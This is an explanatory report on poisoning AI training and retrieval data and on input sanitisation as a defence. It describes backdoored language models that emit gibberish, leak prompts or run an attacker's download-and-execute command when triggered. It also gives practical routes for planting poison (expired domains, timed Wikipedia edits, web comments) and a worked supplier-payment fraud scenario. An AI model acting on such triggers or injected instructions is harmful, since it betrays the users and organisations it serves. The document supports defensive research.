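# Data poisoning of AI models and input sanitisation as a defence in connected systems

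## What data poisoning and input sanitisation are

Data poisoning means placing material in an AI model's training data or reference documents to change the model's behaviour. The material might be a mislabelled photograph, a doctored web page or an invoice with the wrong bank details. Input sanitisation is a practice from ordinary software in which a program removes, changes or marks the dangerous parts of incoming data before it processes the rest. A connected system is software in which a model reads from or acts on other systems, such as email, databases, websites or payment tools. A poisoned document can lead such a system to take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer, and cleaning the incoming data is the obvious first defence to try.

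### How data reaches a deployed model

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in outside data at several stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, mostly from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers gather this text from sources they do not control, and there is too much of it for anyone to read.

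The later stages of training, called post-training, teach the pretrained model to follow instructions, behave acceptably and use tools. They use much smaller datasets, such as example answers written by people and comparisons in which people pick the better of two outputs. These data are of higher quality, but they may come from many contributors, one of whom could be hostile.

Once a developer deploys the model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed, but new data keeps arriving through the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the software first searches a collection of documents, the knowledge base, and puts the relevant ones in the input together with the user's question. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools. The result of each call, such as a web page, a database row or the text of an email, becomes part of the input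 for the agent's next step. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes that they write during one task and consult in later ones.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access an attacker might have. "Training data control" is the ability to insert or modify training samples. "Resource control" is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read when in use. Resource control is often far easier to get, since anyone can send a company an email. NIST uses "poisoning" only for the training stage, but the wider definition above also covers documents in a knowledge base, where a planted falsehood can mislead the user just as badly.

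### What the attacker can change, knows and wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes an attack in terms of the attacker's capability, knowledge and goal.

An attacker's capability depends first on how much of the data they can change, and which part. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by labelling a picture of a stop sign "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the examples and leaves the labels correct, so the poison can pass a human check of the labels. This distinction comes from classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It fits pretraining poorly, because the model learns to predict the next word in a text, so whoever writes the text supplies both the input and the label.

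An attacker's knowledge of the target ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the replies. Grey-box covers everything in between. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but they give defenders a worst case to test against. An attacker with less knowledge can build a surrogate (a similar model trained on similar data), craft the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the real target.

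An attacker's crudest goal is general damage, where the model gets worse at everything. A second goal is to implant a false belief, so that the model gives a wrong answer on one subject and behaves normally elsewhere. A third is to implant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger (a word, a string, a situation) is present. The output or action the attacker wants is called the payload. With agents, the payload can be a harmful action, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a confidential document to a stranger, and an attacker can bring it about through a false belief or a backdoor.

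General damage is the easiest of these to notice, because ordinary accuracy tests detect it. It may also be the hardest to achieve against large models. Cinà and colleagues note that in the indiscriminate attacks on deep neural networks they surveyed, the attacker was assumed to control a large fraction of the training set. They leave open whether such attacks work in practice.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

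Researchers formulate training-time poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In the inner problem, the victim unknowingly trains a model on clean data plus poison, which produces a set of weights. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison that will lead to the weights most useful to them.

In symbols, let D be the clean training data and P the poison, drawn from the set S of everything the attacker is able to plant. Let θ stand for the weights. L is the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on its training data. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attacker gets the desired result. The attacker solves:

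> minimise A(θ′) over P in S, where θ′ minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) over θ

The outer line describes the attacker's objective, and the inner condition describes the victim's training, which sets θ. The attacker never modifies θ directly.

The choice of A sets the type of attack. For general damage, A is the negative of the model's loss on clean test examples, so the attacker gains as the errors grow. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues add the loss on clean examples to the loss on a few target examples that carry the attacker's chosen label. The attacker keeps the first term small so that the model stays accurate for everyone else and nobody becomes suspicious. A backdoor uses the same sum, but its target examples contain the trigger.

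In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) developed a poisoning attack on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The classifier was trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Their method copied an image from one class and flipped its label. It then retrained the classifier, calculated which small change to the image would most increase the error on 500 separate validation images, made that change, and repeated these steps until the error stopped rising. In the runs they show, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate from flipping the label alone. The attacker in this experiment knew the training data, and results varied widely between runs, as expected with so few images.

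Retraining a large neural network after every adjustment to the poison takes far more computation than retraining a small classifier, so attackers use approximations. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient descent, which estimates how the poison should change without fully solving the inner problem of training the model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the remaining attack methods as heuristic approaches to the same two-level problem. The simplest shortcut is to skip the optimisation and write examples that pair a trigger with a payload, so that the model learns the connection during training. According to Cinà and colleagues, such attacks take less computation but may be less effective and easier to detect.

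There is also a limit to how much poisoning a learning algorithm can withstand. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* calls it well known that if an adversary can corrupt a share of at least ε/(1+ε) of the training examples at will, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε on any nontrivial learning problem, however much data it receives. For a target error of 1%, that share is just under 1% (our own calculation). The result concerns overall error in the worst case, but a backdoor need not raise overall error at all. In experiments from 2025, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes.

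### Weights and inputs, falsehoods and instructions

Poisoned training data changes the model's weights. Deleting a poisoned web page does not change a model that has already learned from it, and the effect can appear in conversations that have no visible link to the page.

Poisoned retrieval data changes only the input. Because θ stays fixed, the inner half of the two-level problem disappears, and the attacker just needs a document that the search will fetch and that will then produce the desired output. No retraining is needed, so the attacker can try many versions against a similar model. The document has no effect if the search never fetches it, and removing it from the knowledge base ends its direct influence, though not the influence of any notes the agent wrote or payments it made in the meantime. Memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or instructions in an agent's notes, falls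 between the two cases because it leaves the weights unchanged but its effect outlasts the document that caused it.

Planted text can also be divided into false content and hidden instructions. If a document gives a wrong account number, the model repeats it as it would a correct one. If a document contains hidden instructions, the model follows them as if they came from its user, which is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately.

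Poisoning with false content does not depend on that flaw. Even if engineers separated instructions from data perfectly, a model could still read a forged supplier record and treat it as true. A defence that looks for commands will miss a false statement that contains none, so a buyer can learn little about how well a defence handles one kind of poisoning from its measured success against the other.

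### Input sanitisation in ordinary software

In ordinary software, sanitisation removes or neutralises parts of the input that a programmer can identify in advance as dangerous. For example, web browsers treat an angle bracket as the possible start of page code, so a website that lets visitors post comments either strips out such characters or escapes them, which means replacing them with codes that the browser displays as harmless symbols. A related method, validation, rejects input that does not fit an expected form, such as an account number with a missing digit. These methods work because the receiving program follows a fixed grammar, and the programmer can look up which characters matter. They do not test whether the input is true, so validation would accept a thief's account number that has the right number of digits.

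Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "sanitisation" and broadened its meaning. Cinà and colleagues use "training data sanitization" for removing potentially harmful examples before training and "test data sanitization" for filtering out inputs that may carry a trigger when the model is in use. The defender has to judge from statistics or meaning which examples look wrong, because there is no list of dangerous characters to check against.

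### Early history

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack fed fake network traffic to Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, causing it to generate incorrect signatures.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sent spam filled with ordinary English words. When the victim correctly marked it as spam and retrained the filter, the spam scores of those words rose, and the filter began classifying legitimate mail as spam. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most people, but the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained several times as many words as all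 the other mail combined. A narrower attack targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets tested.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied label flipping in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) and presented crafted digit images a year later.

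Backdoors first appeared in image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and checks the result on test images that the firm has never seen. They trained a classifier for American street signs that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note, was stuck on the sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so the classifier would have passed the customer's check. The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

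Attacks on text came later than attacks on images, since a sentence has no pixels to adjust invisibly. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists words, whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used in text. Language models widened the range of payloads from a wrong category to writing insecure code or no longer refusing requests when a certain phrase appears, and agents later extended it to actions.

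### An example: the supplier payment

An invented company, a pump manufacturer, uses an AI assistant in its accounts office. The assistant reads emails from suppliers, searches a knowledge base of contracts and supplier records, keeps notes from one month to the next, and prepares payments for a clerk to approve. One supplier, Norvane Castings, has a bank account ending in 4417. An attacker wants the next payment to go to an account ending in 9082, and could plant the false number, or a disposition to accept it, in six places:

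1. In the pretraining text, by publishing web pages that give 9082 as Norvane's account. This is a poor way to plant a single number, because the assistant will normally have a supplier record in front of it. A backdoor that makes the model accept new bank details whenever a certain phrase appears would be worth more to the attacker.
2. In the post-training data. If the company adapts the model using its own past correspondence, the attacker's old emails may be in the archive.
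3. In an email to the assistant. The attached invoice may simply state the wrong account, or the text may contain a hidden instruction to update the supplier record.
4. In the knowledge base, as a sheet of "revised supplier details" that the search fetches when the invoice arrives.
5. In the assistant's notes. After reading one bad email, the assistant records that Norvane has changed banks, and next month it misdirects payment for a genuine invoice.
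6. In a tool result, for example a web page that the assistant opens to confirm the account number.

The last four require no access to the model's training, and the email requires only an address to send it to. A single message can also lead to several of them. If the assistant checks a new invoice against its notes and the supplier record, and all three give 9082, the match looks like confirmation even if every copy came from one forged email.

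## How poisoned documents get into training data

To poison a model's pretraining, an outsider has to get text into a collection that other people gather and filter. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public web archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each monthly release at roughly two billion items. Developers extract the plain text and run it through a curation pipeline, a series of filters that remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages. A poisoned page can affect the model only if its text survives extraction and filtering.

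### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early studies of poisoning examined the damage an attacker could do if they could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set at all, and found two ways that worked on the datasets of the time.

One attack exploits the way researchers publish large image collections. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, many collections contain only captions and links, and each user downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. They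 bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a single training run with 1,000 replaced images, the attack changed how the model classified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. As a defence, they proposed cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files that change if the files change. The publisher lists a hash for each image, and the user discards any image that no longer matches. The publishers of six datasets adopted the idea. However, this check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original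 hash.

The second way exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy made between a false edit and its removal keeps the edit. In 2022, the software that made the English snapshots started on known dates and went through the articles in order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the reversions in their data took more than an hour. Without accounting for limits on how fast one person can edit or bans on abusive accounts, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

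Wikipedia could prevent most of this by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues found that editors made about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. The researchers passed these proposals on to Wikipedia. They had no equally simple fix for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct it.

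### Tampered datasets and models

An attacker can avoid the crawler by publishing a poisoned dataset or model for others to download. Anyone can copy an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), train it further on poisoned examples and upload the result under a plausible name. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. An attacker would still have to persuade people to use the model.

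If the pump manufacturer from the earlier example built its accounts assistant on such a model, filtering its own data would not help, because the poisoning happened before the download. Checking the file's hash could reveal that someone swapped the file after publication, but if the publisher is the attacker, the hash will match the poisoned file.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training collection. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection that is almost entirely Common Crawl pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore chose public comment sections as a way into the rest of the web. Their attacker runs software that posts comments in many places, as spammers and propagandists already do. The attacker doesn't own any websites or know which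 pages a developer will use.

Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

> P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that a page lets visitors post content. A scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl detected comments on 3.4% of them.

The second is the chance that the comment remains after text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter. To measure this without posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The poison was in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases. They also set up their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that an automated program could post there without an account under the default settings.

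The third is the chance that the page passes the filters, for which they used the Dolma 3 filters. Rule-based filters first remove pages that are on a blocklist, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or repetitive text. A language filter then keeps only pages that appear to be in English. Last, a quality classifier scores each page, and the score must exceed a threshold set for the page's topic. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pages that each contain a hostile comment. We calculated the page counts ourselves.

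| Step | Share of remaining pages that survive | Pages left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 719 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 207 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 84 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 39 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished collection.

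### How many pages an attacker would have to try

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the training data (our calculation, 250 ÷ 0.00134). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider it within reach of automated commenting.

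But that number applies to an attacker who picks pages blindly, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. An attacker can see whether a page has a comment section before trying to post. If they try only pages with comments, the first probability becomes 1 and the chance of inclusion rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. They would then need about 6,300 pages (again our own calculation), and fewer if they also skipped pages that aren't in English.

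The 6,300 figure rests on several assumptions, and most of them favour the attacker:

- Every comment gets posted and stays up until the crawler's next visit. Graf and colleagues simulated this step, so spam filters and moderators had no chance to interfere.
- The attacker can post on every page that has comments. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker who never registers and doesn't check beforehand would need about 28,000 pages (our own calculation).
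- The developer uses Common Crawl and filters like those of Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues tested only this one pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.
- A page with one short hostile comment counts as a poisoned document. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments were written as poison, and a page that is mostly an ordinary article may have a weaker effect.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on this kind of poison and found that it measurably shifted the models' preferences between rival companies. Each step from comment section to model is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown the whole route working on the live web.

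### Why the filters miss a hostile comment

The filters work on whole documents. A 40-word comment added to a well-written article of 1,000 words makes up about 4% of the text and hardly changes the page's length, language or quality score. Whether the comment gets into the training data therefore depends mostly on the article.

The measurements fit this explanation. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had passed, but this did not significantly improve survival. Attackers therefore gain little from polishing the text, but a clumsy comment also does about as well as a careful one.

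A quality score also has little to do with truth. One of the test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and it passed with a score about 300 times the threshold. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in tests on the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of this text passed filtering, but 91.9% passed when a full stop was added to the end of each paragraph.

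An alternative is to have a language model check each document for errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with six models on a sample of deliberately faulty text and code. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.92, while the models agreed with the humans at between 0.16 and 0.57.

### Rewriting removes triggers better than it removes claims

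Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This could act as a defence, though nobody designed it as one, because an odd string of characters is unlikely to survive a paraphrase. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed all the filters. They planted four kinds of poison, with 257 to 310 pages for each, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

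Rewriting almost entirely removed the two most artificial kinds of poisoned text. Answers made of random characters survived on 1.2% of pages, and answers that repeated the question word for word survived on 1.0%. The third kind paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The harmful content survived on 70.0% of pages but the trigger on only 6.7%, so the two would rarely appear together in the training data. The fourth kind, a plain claim that one company's products are better than another's, survived on 65.3% of pages.

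A backdoor of the third kind would therefore become much harder to plant. If the trigger survives on 6.7% of pages, an attacker would need comments on about 94,000 pages instead of 6,300 (our own calculation). Rewriting helps much less against a false statement in ordinary language, because a good paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

### Why advertisements fail as a route

Advertising seems unlikely to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though it looks like an easier way to put text on other people's pages. Networks such as Google's place adverts on thousands of websites without each owner's approval, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages. In 92.9% of cases the slot was an empty placeholder, because a visitor's browser runs a script to fetch the advert and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

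Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Three-quarters of the ad slots then filled with a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, none of it written by advertisers.

This result covers only adverts that a network places automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other material that a website's owner approves, and there is some evidence that such paid text does get into training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of a press release that a Chinese state broadcaster distributed in 2023. The model completed it almost word for word. DFRLab's audit also found that articles from Glassbridge, a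 network of Chinese public-relations firms, reached Common Crawl only as empty pages because the sites used scripts to load their text.

### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, none of which they tested. One is comment-aware extraction, in which the software identifies the parts of a page that visitors wrote and either removes them or filters them separately. This addresses the weakness most directly, since a hostile comment would no longer be judged together with the article above it. However, removing all comments would also remove a lot of useful writing, and visitors write nearly everything on a discussion forum page.

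Provenance-aware filtering uses a record of where text came from. A developer could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, or mark them for closer checking. This method is cruder than comment-aware extraction because it penalises an article for having an open comment form, but it doesn't require software that can tell articles from comments on every website.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls of each page and flag pages where visitors have added text. On its own, this would flag every active comment section. The comparison would be more useful for detecting campaigns of automated commenting, which should make the same claim appear on thousands of unrelated pages between one crawl and the next.

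Website owners can also reduce the share of pages open to attack by requiring accounts, limiting how often each visitor can post, and moderating submissions. Because so many of these pages run on WordPress, changing its default settings could have a large effect.

### Deliberate campaigns

Some people are already openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers a stream of text and code containing deliberate errors. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Landymore wrote that it was not yet clear how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could filter the material out.

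Zhang and colleagues have answered part of the second question. They collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two-thirds contained at least one real defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact. They then ran the code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a site like GitHub, which a tool called Slopinator already automates.

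Much less of this material has turned up in actual collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses where people were running Poison Fountain or a tarpit. In FineWeb, a widely used filtered collection, they found one page, from a tarpit. The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that can plant a backdoor, because a backdoor needs many examples that connect the same trigger to the same payload, whereas Poison Fountain produces a different set of errors for almost every request. It is meant to cause general damage, which probably takes far more poison. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the material gets into the collections, but did not train a model on it to measure its effect.

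Some of the campaign's supporters also limit its reach. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts hidden links to the poisoned text on every page, but by default it also tells crawlers not to follow them, so only crawlers that ignore this instruction will collect the text.

Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding future models bad information until they become less useful. Reported successes tend to involve AI search, where the model looks up a false page when someone asks a question. For example, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a DuckDuckGo search summary that falsely reported Donald Trump's death from rabies. This is not evidence that anyone has changed a model's training.

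DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, exists partly to influence language models. Its sites publish directories that make their pages easy for crawlers to find. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but it could not test whether the Pravda articles had affected a model, because the Llama model it used was trained on data up to December 2023, before the network published most of them.

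DFRLab tested two older Russian sources on the same model. One was an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The other was a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the site, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

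## What poisoned documents do to a model during training

Researchers measure the effect of poisoned documents by training one model on clean data and another on the same data with them added, then comparing the two models. Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than those in commercial products.

### How training links a trigger to a payload

In pretraining, the model goes through each document token by token and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss, L, adds up how badly it did:

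> L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a document, and the sum runs over every token in the training data. A token that the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01% adds about 9.2. After each batch of documents, the training program changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A typical backdoor document contains ordinary text, then the trigger, then the payload. When the model first trains on one, it assigns the payload a very low probability, so the loss is high and a large update makes the payload more likely after the trigger. After enough of these documents, the model assigns the payload a high probability, and further copies change little.

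Training on clean documents keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. If the payload became more likely after ordinary text, the loss on clean documents would rise, and the next updates would reverse the change. But clean documents that don't contain the trigger have very little effect on what the model predicts after it. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that rarely occurs in ordinary text. A common phrase would appear in many clean documents with harmless continuations, and each would weaken the phrase's link to the payload.

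### Why capability tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually check a model with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as school science or common sense. A backdoor changes a benchmark score only if its trigger appears in the questions, and the developer doesn't know what trigger to include. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Pythia, a family of open research models, with a backdoored copy on eight benchmarks. The largest difference in scores was one percentage point.

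The poisoning isn't noticeable in the training loss either. The 250 poisoned documents in their main experiment contain about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. Even if training lowered the loss on every poisoned token by 10, the average loss over the whole dataset would change by about 0.000016 (our calculation).

A tester might still find a backdoor by accident if the model also reacted to strings that resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested such strings on their poisoned Pythia models. Right after poisoning, the models sometimes reacted to them, but further training on clean data quickly removed most of these reactions, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Poison that arrives early in pretraining may therefore be harder to notice by the end of training.

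### A simple backdoor needs about 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text, which suggested that large models are safer. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination.

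Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a payload of gibberish made up of 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers tested each model by giving it the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 100 means roughly that each token had a 1% chance. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

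With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 20 times that share, 0.0035%, for the smallest. At every size, the backdoor appeared at a similar point in training, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the dilution by extra clean data. The mechanism above also suggests that dilution has little effect, since clean text without the trigger weakens the link only slightly. In a second experiment, they continued the training of a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a payload that switched the output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether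 these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they then trained on clean data only, the success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 documents is for an easy payload, gibberish, which requires no skill from the model and would be more of a nuisance than a theft. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, needs more documents. They also did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training. In a small test on the language-switching backdoor, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which the answer stays in English even when the question is in German, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But those examples directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload may not have any like them.

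### Which payloads survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already followed poison from pretraining into finished chatbots. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied two kinds of clean post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers. They tested four payloads separately:

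- Gibberish after a trigger survived almost completely. In some models it appeared in response to every test prompt, and it still clearly survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- Prompt leaking, in which the trigger makes the model repeat the text in its input, also survived. An attacker could use it to read confidential instructions. It was the only payload that worked clearly better in larger models.
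- False beliefs survived too. The poison made models favour one brand of printer or give the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer, without any trigger.
- A backdoor for answering harmful requests did not measurably survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although their output often became incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect their models were too weak to combine the trigger with a coherent harmful answer. We think the safety training also worked against this payload more directly than the other three, because it consisted of refusals and other safe responses to harmful requests.

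### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison in pretraining could make a finished agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the filtered web collection FineWeb. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then with direct preference optimisation, and finally with reinforcement learning on shell tasks with checkable results. This produced command-line agents, which turn requests in English into commands for the computer to run.

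The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change what the backdoor does, even long after training, by replacing the script.

The study compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for example in a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's computers. An attacker who uses the second trigger doesn't need access to the victim's machine.

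Hu and colleagues tested each agent on about 1,000 requests per trigger, running each request 32 times. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once. The table shows the results at 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of their two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
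|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The averages hide large differences between runs. For the middle model with the file-path trigger, success over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

With the rare string, the attack succeeds on 1.8% of single attempts and on 10.5% of requests when each is tried 32 times. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of requests (our own calculation). Success must therefore be concentrated in a minority of requests, and repeating the others gains the attacker little.

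Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from an average of 30.2% after pretraining alone to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was probably lower after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, so teaching it to act as an agent also made it better at carrying out the payload.

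The usual tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the payload on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string requests, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

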